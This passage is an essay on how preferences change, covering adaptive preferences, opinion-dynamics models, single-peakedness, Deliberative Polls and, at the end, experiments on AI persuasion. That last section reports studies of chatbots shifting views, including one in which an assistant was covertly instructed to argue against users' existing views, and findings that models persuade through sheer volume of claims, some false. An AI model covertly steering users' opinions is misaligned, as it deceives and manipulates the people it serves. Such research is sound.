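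Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects several ways Elster's book tries to distinguish sour grapes from character planning. Elster describes sour grapes as a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He also says that sour grapes happen behind a person's back. But most changes in what we want happen that way, including getting hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks these threaten our independence. Finally, Elster suggests that in character planning, people's ordinary preferences are shaped by their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient desires. If the second desire quietly suppresses the first, she hardly seems more independent.

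Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes involve *covert influence*, meaning that the person cannot hold the preference while being aware of its true explanation. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted he did so only because they were too high. Character planning is never covert. If Dov can say, "I couldn't get welding, so I decided to get interested in pottery, and now I prefer it," his preference passes Colburn's test.

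In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by the result instead of the process. Character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, and sour grapes do not. If Dov now ranks pottery above welding but still admires, in every other context, the qualities that made him want to weld, his preferences are not coherent. Colburn thinks this puts too much weight on what people prefer and too little on how they came to prefer it. Bovens's criterion has an advantage for anyone applying a fairness test, though, because an outsider could check it by asking about related choices. A single ranking of the courses would not be enough for either test.

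People outside philosophy may be more tolerant of adaptation than Elster was. In a survey reported in *Adaptive Preferences*, participants read about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to her situation, and tended to regard her attitudes as rational, free and part of who she was. Someone can hold this view and still think her situation is unjust. Accepting abuse may be the most sensible response when every alternative is worse, and the injustice is then that she has no better alternative.

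### Valuing what one has

Fables and life histories do not show how often people's preferences shift in an ordinary allocation, or in which direction. *Fair Allocation of Improvements* (2025) studied how to assign new apartments to people who already have old ones, and tested for an *endowment effect*, in which people value a good differently once they own it. The estimate for having a renovated apartment was −15.57%, which would mean that a person's valuation falls by that much when they gain the renovation and rises by as much when they lose it. Overall, however, the results provided no evidence for an endowment effect. The researchers were unsure enough to calculate envy with both raw and adjusted valuations.

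A shift of that size could easily change whether an allocation is judged fair. Suppose a tenant values a renovation at 100 and a balcony at 110, and gives up her renovated flat for one with a balcony. If losing the renovation raises its value to her to about 116, she will envy whoever has it now. If losing it instead lowers its value to about 84, she will be more content with the exchange than she expected. If people generally come to want what they have lost, envy-free allocations will tend to stop being envy-free, and if they grow attached to what they have, almost any allocation may come to look fair.

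### Discussing a fixed budget

People may also adjust what they ask for before they receive anything, because more money for one purpose means less for another. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues studied this in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (2019), using experiments with students in groups of three or four. Each student privately wrote down how to divide a fixed total, discussed it with the group for up to 30 minutes, and then privately wrote down a final answer.

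The first problem had a correct solution, the division of $10 million that would make a device perform best. Before the discussion, 34.6% of the 104 students got it wrong. Afterwards, 27 of the 30 groups agreed on an answer, and all 27 were right. In three of the problems without a correct solution, most groups still agreed, and most students ended up within the range of their group's starting proposals for every item.

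| What the groups divided | Groups that agreed | Students who ended within the starting range | Correlation of predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients in food for a sea voyage | 17 of 23 | 72 of 80 | 0.83 |
| New posts among three university departments | 28 of 34 | 105 of 118 | 0.81 |
| State tax revenue among four purposes | 31 of 34 | 101 of 118 | 0.81 |

The predictions came from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average one another's views while staying partly attached to their own starting point. After the discussion, the researchers measured influence by asking each student to divide 100 imaginary chips among the group's members, including themselves, according to how much each had shaped the student's final answer. They did not adjust the model to improve the fit. But students who had moved towards someone's view may have given that person more chips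 because they had moved, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The students received none of the money, posts or food, so the experiments are evidence about how discussion changes proposals for dividing resources, not about how people feel once they live with the division.

A proposal can also change while the preference behind it stays the same. In the model in *Multi-Topic Projected Opinion Dynamics for Resource Allocation* (Wankhede, Mandal and colleagues, 2025), each person has a fixed internal preference for how much to spend on each item, and a stated allocation that can move. The stated allocation drifts towards the internal preference and the allocations of people they trust, and away from those of people they distrust. The model caps its total at the person's budget. Wankhede and colleagues proved that the stated allocations always approach a set of resting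 points. If distrust is weak enough compared with people's attachment to their own preferences, there is only one resting point, and the allocations approach it wherever they start.

When nobody distrusts anybody, a person with money to spare settles on a weighted average of their own preference and their neighbours' final stated preferences. A person who runs out of money has to cut something. In one simulation, a person with a budget of about 183 allocated nothing to the first item, 103 to the second and 80 to the third. When the researchers raised that budget to 800 without changing anyone else's, the same person allocated 25, 144 and 117.

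Anyone who saw this person choose only under the smaller budget would conclude that they had no interest in the first item. It would look like sour grapes, although the internal preference had not changed. Offering more money is one way to tell the difference. Someone who was only economising will ask for the item again, but someone whose preferences have adapted may not.

### When losing a vote makes people stubborn

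People who lose a vote badly may become less willing to compromise. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) analyses a series of discussions that each end in a vote. A person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a budget that should go to courses, and the result of the vote is the median opinion. People whose opinion is within a set distance (the threshold) of that result are willing to compromise in the next discussion. The others refuse to change their opinion during that discussion, but they still influence everyone else.

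Their main example has five people, whom we can take to be the workshop's members. Esther wants to spend everything on courses, so her opinion is 1, and the other four want to spend nothing on them, so theirs is 0. They all listen equally to everyone. The weight people keep on the view they brought to the discussion is their *stubbornness*, which is one tenth when they are willing to compromise. The share that a person's initial view has in the final one is their *influence weight*. If votes had no effect on stubbornness, the five would eventually agree on 1/5, and everyone's influence weight would be 1/5. With the feedback from voting, they agree on 5/7. Esther's influence weight is 5/7, and each of the others has 1/14.

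At the start, the median is 0 and Esther is as far from it as she can be, so she does not move during the first discussion. The other four are barely attached to their own views and drift up to 9/14 (about 0.64), which becomes the new median. Esther is now about 0.36 away from it, and if the threshold is at least that large, she begins to compromise. From then on, all five are equally stubborn, and they meet at their average, (1 + 4 × 9/14)/5 = 5/7.

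Esther would have even more influence if she were less tolerant. With a threshold between about 0.13 and 0.36, she would hold out for a second discussion and end with an influence weight of about 0.90. Her advantage depends on how easily the others give way. If they have stubbornness θ and she starts to compromise after one discussion, her influence weight is 1/(1 + 4θ), which is 5/7 when θ is 0.1 but only 1/3 when θ is 0.5. The model also assumes that the other four keep listening to Esther as attentively as before, even though she refuses to compromise. Wang and colleagues offer no data on whether real people would, and some would surely stop listening.

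Wang and colleagues proved that opinions in this model always converge, provided that the pattern of influence stays the same and everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly. They never cycle as the fickle group's did. People may still disagree once their opinions have settled. For example, if two people start at 0 and two at 1, the median is one half, and with any threshold below one half, all four will stay where they started. Agreement is certain if the threshold is at least half the distance between the two most extreme starting opinions.

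Repeated discussion can also produce agreement without any feedback from votes. Tian and Wang, in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016), showed that a group can reach consensus over a series of issues even when it would generally fail to on a single issue. The votes add a bias towards whoever starts furthest from the majority.

In the workshop, that bias is enough to reverse a clear majority. If the five members voted between tools and courses, each choosing courses only if their opinion was above one half, the first vote would go four to one for tools. After one discussion, all five would vote for courses, and they would do so at every later vote because once everyone has reached 5/7, nobody is far enough from the result to object. This unanimous verdict depends ten times as much on Esther's initial opinion as on anyone else's.

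## Preferences that respond to other people

Esther gained her influence partly because the votes made her refuse to compromise, and partly because the other four members kept averaging their views with hers anyway. Averaging can reverse a verdict by itself, before anyone has voted or received anything. It is also central to *opinion dynamics*, the mathematical study of how people change one another's views.

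### Averaging everyone's views

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the standard model in 1974. Each of n people has a view that we can write as a number, such as their support for a plan on a scale from 0 to 1. In every round, each person replaces their view with a weighted average of everyone's current views:

x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t).

Here x_i(t) is person i's view after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j's view. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 for each person, and stay the same from round to round.

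Suppose three people vote on a plan, and each votes yes if their support is at least 0.5. Person 1 starts at 0.9 and the other two at 0.4. Person 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on their own view and 0.1 on each of the others. Persons 2 and 3 each put a weight of 0.6 on their own view and 0.4 on person 1's.

| Round | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2–1 against |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3–0 for |
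| 2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 3–0 for |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.712 | 3–0 for |
| Limit | 0.733 | 0.733 | 3–0 for |

One round of discussion turns a two-to-one rejection into unanimous approval. The final shared view is an average weighted by each person's influence. A person's influence weight is calculated by multiplying the influence weight of each person who listens to them (including themselves) by the weight that listener gives them, then adding the results. If the three influence weights are π₁, π₂ and π₃, then π₁ = 0.8π₁ + 0.4π₂ + 0.4π₃. Persons 2 and 3 are in the same position, so π₂ = π₃ and π₁ = 4π₂. The weights must add up to 1, so they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The shared view is therefore 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.733.

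The vote would have reversed even without person 1's outsized influence. The three started with an average support of 0.567, which is above 0.5, so with equal influence they would all have ended at 0.567 and still approved the plan unanimously. A majority vote depends on the person in the middle, and averaging can reverse it by pulling that person towards the mean. Unequal influence would have changed the outcome if persons 2 and 3 had started at 0.25. Equal influence would then have led to 0.467 and a unanimous no, but the weights in the example would have led to 0.683 and a unanimous yes.

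Discussion preserves the group's average, whatever people's starting views, if and only if everyone has the same influence weight. This requires the weights each person receives, including the one they give themselves, to add up to 1. In the example, person 1 receives 1.6 and the others 0.7 each. If person 1 instead put 0.2 on their own view and 0.4 on each of the others, everyone would receive 1, and the average would stay at 0.567 in every round. A rule that adds up support and compares the total with a fixed threshold would then give the same answer before and after the discussion, but majority rule would give different answers.

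Unequal influence also wastes information. If the three views were independent and equally reliable estimates of a fact, influence weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would make the shared view only as reliable as a plain average of two such estimates. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that the shared view of a group like this becomes accurate as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's weight approaches zero.

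The group is certain to agree eventually if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and views do not cycle at a fixed interval. One person who puts some weight on their own view is enough to prevent such a cycle. Suppose instead that person 1 always adopts the average of the other two, who simply copy person 1. Support goes from 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, then back again, so the plan alternates forever between losing and winning by two votes to one. The fickle group of nine voters had a similar cycle, but they were reacting to their own decisions, while these three react only to one another.

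Disagreement lasts if a group splits into two halves whose members listen only to their own half, since each half then reaches its own agreement. If everybody listens to a small circle whose members listen only to one another, that circle has all the influence weight. An assistant that everyone consults and nobody can persuade would have all the influence weight for the same reason.

### Staying attached to a starting point

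People in DeGroot's model forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness, which keeps pulling each person back to their initial view:

x_i(t + 1) = (1 − θ_i) × (the weighted average from DeGroot's model) + θ_i x_i(0).

Here θ_i is person i's stubbornness, from 0 to 1, and x_i(0) is their initial view. This is the model that predicted how students would change their proposals after discussing a fixed budget. If everyone's stubbornness is 0, it is the same as DeGroot's model, and if someone's is 1, their view never changes. The next table shows the final views of the three people in the example when they are all equally stubborn.

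| Stubbornness | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 3–0 for |
| 0.25 | 0.793 | 0.614 | 3–0 for |
| 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.525 | 3–0 for |
| 0.6 | 0.852 | 0.495 | 2–1 against |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2–1 against |

Discussion reverses the vote only if stubbornness is about 0.58 or lower. At 0.5 the three people still vote the same way, but they no longer share one view, so one set of influence weights cannot describe them all. Person 1's initial view makes up seven eighths of person 1's final view and a quarter of each other person's final view.

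In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, Boudourides (2026) shows that each person's view settles at a single final value if everyone is at least slightly stubborn or listens, directly or through a chain of others, to someone who is. Making one person slightly less stubborn then changes the final views in proportion to the gap between that person's starting view and what they end up hearing from others. If there is no gap, that person's stubbornness makes no difference.

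Two people with any stubbornness who start from different views can never fully agree, because each is always drawn back towards their own initial view. If only one person is stubborn and everyone else listens to them at least indirectly, everyone eventually adopts that person's initial view. Suppose person 2 has a stubbornness of 0.01 and the other two have none. The group will end at 0.4 and reject the plan unanimously, even though person 2's influence weight in DeGroot's model was only 1/6. But the three first come close to agreeing on 0.733 and need roughly 700 rounds to fall below 0.5, so the final view is irrelevant to a committee that meets a dozen times.

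### Ignoring distant views

In 2002, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published a model in which people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. This is known as *bounded confidence*. In each round, person i moves to the plain average of all views within a distance ε of their own:

x_i(t + 1) = the average of x_j(t) over everyone with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε.

The average includes the person's own view. The people someone listens to can change from round to round, whereas the weights in DeGroot's model stay fixed.

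In the three-person example, person 1 is 0.5 away from the others. If ε is below 0.5, nobody moves and the plan loses by two to one. If ε is 0.5 or more, all three move to 0.567 in one round and approve it. Adding one person in the middle can have the same effect as greater tolerance. If ε is 0.3 and a fourth person joins at 0.65, the newcomer hears everybody, while person 1 still cannot hear persons 2 and 3. After one round, person 1 is at 0.775, persons 2 and 3 are at 0.483, and the newcomer is at 0.588. Everyone is now within 0.3 of everyone else, so all four move to 0.582 in the next round and approve the plan.

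If everybody starts within ε of everybody else, they agree after one round. A gap wider than ε between neighbouring views never closes, because the people on each side average only among themselves. Koglin, Lindner and colleagues (2026) review the proven results about the model in *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems*. If n people can all hear everyone within range and all update at once, their views always stop changing, after a number of rounds that grows no faster than n³. By then any two people either agree completely or are more than ε apart. If a social network also limits who can hear whom, views may keep oscillating without ever settling completely.

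### Adopting a view that somebody already holds

Koglin and colleagues think averaging is often unrealistic. In their version, people still listen only to those nearby, but each adopts a view that one of them already holds, such as the median. Views can therefore die out, but no new compromise views can appear.

Adopting the median view instead of averaging can reverse the outcome. If the three people in the example can all hear one another and each adopts the median view, everyone moves to 0.4 and the plan loses unanimously. With the same starting views and tolerance, averaging led to unanimous approval. Predicting how a discussion will affect a vote therefore requires knowing how people combine what they hear as well as whom they listen to.

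More generally, a person sorts the m views they can hear from largest to smallest and adopts the one in position f(m). When m increases by one, f(m) must either stay the same or increase by one. The median, the largest, the smallest and the k-th largest view all meet this condition. Koglin and colleagues proved that in groups using such a rule, views eventually stop changing. If everyone updates at once, this takes at most n − 1 rounds. If people update one at a time, the number of updates grows no faster than n²ℓ², where ℓ is the number of different views at the start, or n²ℓ for the median.

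Groups whose rule breaks the condition may never settle. Suppose three people hold the views 0, 1 and 2, and each hears all views within a distance of 1, including their own. Anyone who hears two views adopts the larger, and anyone who hears three adopts the smallest. The person at 0 hears 0 and 1, and moves to 1. The person at 1 hears all three, and moves to 0. The person at 2 hears 1 and 2, and stays at 2. The first two people have swapped views, and they will keep swapping forever.

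Other groups can settle but take a very long time. In one of Koglin and colleagues' examples, nearly half the group is at 0, the same number at 1 and one person at 2. Everyone at 0 wants to move to 1, everyone at 1 wants to move to 0, and a randomly chosen person moves at each step. The next person to move is more likely to come from the larger camp, so the numbers keep drifting back towards an even split. The time until one camp is empty grows exponentially with the size of the group, and meanwhile the winner of a vote between 0 and 1 would keep changing. Few people would follow a rule this odd, but it shows that a group may not settle quickly even when its members only adopt views that others already hold.

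### Exchanging rankings

So far each view has been a single number. But the workshop's members rank three plans, and the average of two rankings may not be a ranking. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) avoids this problem by having people average Borda points.

In each round, a person gives every option the Borda points it earns in each ranking they hear, with tied options sharing their points equally. They then average the points, using the same kind of weights as in DeGroot's model, and sort the options by score to get their target ranking. Most of the analysis assumes that people move only one step towards their target per round, where a step ties two neighbouring groups of options or splits a tied group in two. In another version, they jump straight to the target.

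Suppose all five workshop members give everyone equal weight. Ana, Ben and Carla initially rank the plans tools, split, courses, while Dov and Esther rank them split, courses, tools. The tools plan averages 1.2 points, the split plan 1.4 and the courses plan 0.4, so everyone's target ranking is split, tools, courses. In the first round, Ana, Ben and Carla become indifferent between tools and split, and Dov and Esther become indifferent between tools and courses. In the second round, all five reach the target. The tools plan would initially have beaten the split plan by three to two, but it now loses by five to zero.

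The split plan was already the Borda winner before the discussion. When people influence one another through something like a Borda count, their rankings shift toward the Borda result before they vote, and a majority vote then only confirms it. If each member had instead adopted the most common ranking in the group, all five would have put the tools plan first. Even when a group agrees to hold a majority vote after a discussion, the way people happen to influence one another may therefore partly decide which rule determines the outcome.

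In the Borda model, a group stops changing once everybody shares the same ranking. There are only finitely many possible profiles (three options allow 13 rankings with ties, and four allow 75), so a group whose members all update at once must eventually stop changing or repeat a cycle. Boudourides constructed groups that cycle. In one, people stand in a ring and each listens only to the person before them, so suitably chosen rankings move around the ring forever. In another, two people hold opposite rankings of A and B and never change them. Two others each listen mostly to one another and slightly to a different one of the stubborn people. If these two jump to their targets, they swap rankings in every round. If they move one step at a time, they alternate between opposing each other and both being indifferent. Small changes in the weights don't stop the cycle as long as no score comes close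 to a tie.

These cycles don't necessarily change a fairness verdict. If the whole group is on the ring, the number of people holding each ranking never changes, so any rule that treats voters alike gives the same result every time. In the four-person example, A and B tie in every round.

A lopsided group is different. Suppose one person prefers A, two prefer B, and each side listens only to the other. If they jump straight to the other side's preference, the majority switches between B and A forever. If they move one step at a time, all three become indifferent after one round and stay that way.

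All these cycles depend on people changing their minds at the same time. If two people take turns copying each other, they agree after the first turn. Boudourides expects groups to settle in most cases when one person updates at a time, but has no general proof. Real conversations are closer to taking turns, so the cycles are probably rarer than the constructions suggest.

### Why single-peaked preferences prevent cycles

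Discussion may also make preferences easier to combine by bringing them closer to the *single-peaked* pattern, which Black proved rules out majority cycles. Everyone's preferences must fit the same left-to-right order of options, but their favourites can differ. The workshop's profile is single-peaked in the order tools, split, courses, with Ana's favourite at the left end and Dov's in the middle.

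This prevents majority cycles. If an odd number of voters line up from left to right by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Against an option further right, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to their left, which is a majority. Against an option further left, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to their right. The same argument applies to any three of the options on their own, so one of them always beats the other two and the three can't form a cycle. In the workshop, the middle voter supports the tools plan, so it wins.

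Arrow's cyclic profile, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, is not single-peaked. With three options, the one in the middle of a single-peaked order is never anyone's last choice, but each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the middle voter's favourite also makes the ballots easier to trust, because nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Hervé Moulin proved in 1980.

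Unanimity would also prevent cycles but, as Christian List points out, it isn't necessary. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) used results like Black's to reconcile two schools of thought about democracy. Social choice theorists had seemed to show that collective decisions are often unstable or meaningless, while deliberative democrats hoped that discussion would make them rational. Dryzek and List argued that discussion can create the conditions under which voting works.

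It might do so by producing what List calls *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on what a question is about without agreeing on the answer. For instance, people deciding how to generate electricity may come to see the main trade-off as one between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas lies in between. Each person finds their favourite point on that scale and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

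### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports the first empirical test of this idea. It used nine Deliberative Polls, which together covered 13 issues with at least three options each. The organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, sent them balanced briefing materials and invited them to spend a weekend discussing the issue. Participants questioned panels of experts and policymakers and talked in randomly assigned small groups, where moderators tried to stop anyone from dominating. At the end, they answered the original interview questions again. Each analysis used the rankings of between 132 and 343 people.

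Almost no large group is perfectly single-peaked, so List and colleagues measured how close each came. Their score is the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one left-to-right order. A perfectly single-peaked group scores 1. Arrow's cyclic profile scores 2/3, the lowest score possible with three options and no ties. With four options, the minimum is 1/3.

| Type of issue | Number of issues | Average score before | Average change |
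|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| Much attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The average rise across all 13 issues was 0.101. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was for revenue sharing in New Haven, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The three most prominent issues showed no average rise, perhaps because people had discussed them a good deal before the weekend. The number of options varied between issues, which affects the lowest possible score, but the same pattern appeared after a rough adjustment for this.

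Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Most groups did not become more united, but their disagreements became better organised.

The polls offer less support for the claim that discussion removes cycles. On all 13 issues, some option beat or tied with every other before the discussion, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. The discussion did change the winner on eight of the issues. In the Australian poll, held before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, 170 participants at first preferred a directly elected president and 69 preferred one appointed by parliament. After the weekend, 67 preferred the elected president and 209 the appointed one, so the majority's choice had changed.

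A single-peaked profile always has a majority winner, but the winner can change if people's favourites move. In the workshop example, every member's ranking fitted the order tools, split, courses both before and after the members influenced one another through Borda points, but the majority switched from the tools plan to the split plan.

### Doubts about why coherence rises

Participants' preferences might become more single-peaked without much thought. Aldred (2004), in a comment on Dryzek and List's article, agreed that much of the supposed conflict between the two schools was illusory, but thought parts of the article's argument needed more scrutiny. According to List and colleagues, Aldred suggested that people might adopt the rankings of politicians they identify with. If politicians' rankings are nearly single-peaked, their followers' will be too.

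List and colleagues answered this by looking at what participants had learned. On average, the share of factual questions that people answered correctly rose by about 22 percentage points. For the ten issues with enough questions, the researchers then split participants by how much they knew at the end. The single-peakedness score rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest, and the better informed had the larger rise on every issue. On the three prominent issues, the score of the less informed fell by 0.106 on average.

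This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out cue-taking. Nobody assigned participants at random to learn more, and the people who learned most about an issue may also have learned most about where politicians stood on it. But an experiment within the New Haven poll helps show that the discussion itself mattered. The organisers had half the participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss revenue sharing first, and then the two halves swapped topics. In each half, most or all of the rise in the revenue-sharing score came around the time people discussed that topic, rather than while they were reading at home beforehand.

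Meta-agreement might also fail to produce single-peaked preferences. Ana might agree that the split plan lies between the other two but rationally rank it last, because she thinks that half a set of tools and half a set of courses would be useless.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, tested the usual view with computer simulations. Because people in the model may be indifferent between options, the simulations used *single-plateaued* preferences, which let neighbouring options tie for first place. Participants take turns announcing a ranking of three options. After each announcement, listeners adopt the best compromise between their own ranking and the one they just heard, given how much weight they put on the speaker. Discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences. But when participants were strongly biased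 towards their own opinions, it tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Neither result depended on the participants reaching a meta-agreement.

Small changes of mind may be part of the reason, though this is a guess. Someone who moves from tools, split, courses towards courses, split, tools by swapping neighbouring options may pass through tools, courses, split. That ranking puts split, the middle option, last, so it does not fit the common order, although both end points do. Boudourides gives an example of this kind, but also proves that with three options, if everyone starts out single-plateaued in the same order and jumps straight to their Borda targets, they all stay that way. This is because the middle option in every such ranking earns at least as many Borda points as the average of the other two, and weighted averaging cannot change that.

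Groups may also become more coherent because they anchor on whoever speaks first, which is a less attractive explanation. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used nearly the same model to test whether it matters who speaks first. They drew starting rankings and speakers' weights at random, then checked whose initial ranking came closest to the group's final one, counting ties. In groups of three, the first speaker's ranking was closest in 54% of simulations, compared with about 25% for people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35–37% and about 8%. Carrying the most weight was an even bigger advantage than speaking first in groups of three, but the advantage of weight soon disappeared as groups grew.

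These simulated people have no cognitive biases, and each moves only by the amount their weights determine. The first speaker has an advantage simply because the others have all moved before their own turns to speak. But the model assumes that all listeners agree on how much weight each speaker deserves and that nobody moves away from a speaker they distrust. Deliberative Polls also differ from the model because participants talk in many separate small groups and the moderators try to encourage everyone to take part.

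Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that stronger anchoring on the first speaker often went together with larger gains in coherence. Suppose, as an extreme example, that Arrow's three voters start with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and that each listener fully adopts whatever ranking they hear. If the first voter speaks first, all three end up with ABC. The cycle is gone and A wins unanimously, but B would have won if the second voter had spoken first, and C if the third had.

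## How far conversation with an assistant changes views and choices

In models of discussion, the modeller chooses how much weight people put on what they hear, so only experiments can show how much weight real people put on an assistant's arguments. Most of these experiments have measured beliefs or attitudes, a few have measured preferences or choices, and hardly any have tested whether a group's verdict would change. The effects range from almost no change to shifts that could reverse a comfortable majority, depending largely on whether people had a long conversation with an assistant that was trying to persuade them.

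### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader. The researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

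In the first two experiments, talking to an AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Talking to elite competitive debaters, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues, raised it by 8.3 points, and talking to ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7. These figures measure average attitudes, but a vote depends on how many people switch sides. Of those who opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some of them might have changed their answers even without a persuasive conversation.

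The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. A change of mind after such a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the person has learned something true.

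The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant chose to give to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The money was real, but people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

Other researchers have tested persuasion in election campaigns. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes six-minute chats that moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. People may hold firmer views about candidates than about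 policies, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. In everyday use, an assistant can address a topic only when it comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference that makes. They built their own chatbot platform, had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

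- For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view, briefly and only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used it without the instructions, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers measured attitudes with three questions on five-point scales. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.05 of a point in the intended direction, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. They also treated one question as a hypothetical ballot, counting support as a yes vote and every other answer as a no. Covert argument shifted this vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert effect on votes could well be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6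 to 3.7 percentage points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment that pays people to discuss a topic guarantees that they receive the message. But in the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one.

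The covert effect was smaller than the open one only partly because fewer people heard the intended arguments. It was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for how many people had heard the arguments, the covert effect doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to persuade them had over twice as many conversations in which it tried, but they were no more persuaded than people whose habits gave it few.

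The 21-point figure therefore describes people in a sustained conversation with an assistant that is trying to change their minds on that topic. Such conversations are probably rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

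The effect could be larger than 1 point, because the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. But pushing harder might drive users away. People in the covert group already found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less keen to keep using it.

The workshop's members are in between, because all five discussed the plans with the assistant but nobody told it to favour one. A side experiment on the same platform comes closer to their situation, although one version of its assistant did take a side. Paid participants discussed social media with an assistant that presented either a positive view or a balanced one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income.

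### Influence without instructions to persuade

An assistant can also change people's views when nobody has told it to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which 1,912 people read about two events in American history, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. They read either summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote by default or the Wikipedia entries. Those who read the AI summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events, even though the information was accurate. Participants did not converse with the assistant, and the comparison cannot show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to neutral. Karell thinks the effect could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the study did not test this.

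Conversation may also briefly change people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values.

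People who had talked to an assistant gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 of a point on a six-point scale. This was mainly because they rated personal advancement as more important, while their concern for others hardly fell. All three assistants moved people in the same direction, and the shift had disappeared by the next dilemma. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain some of the difference.

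The workshop's members care about one another's shares, so a member who votes straight after talking to the assistant might vote differently from one who waits a day. But Rahman and colleagues did not test any votes.

### A debate in which the chatbot gave way

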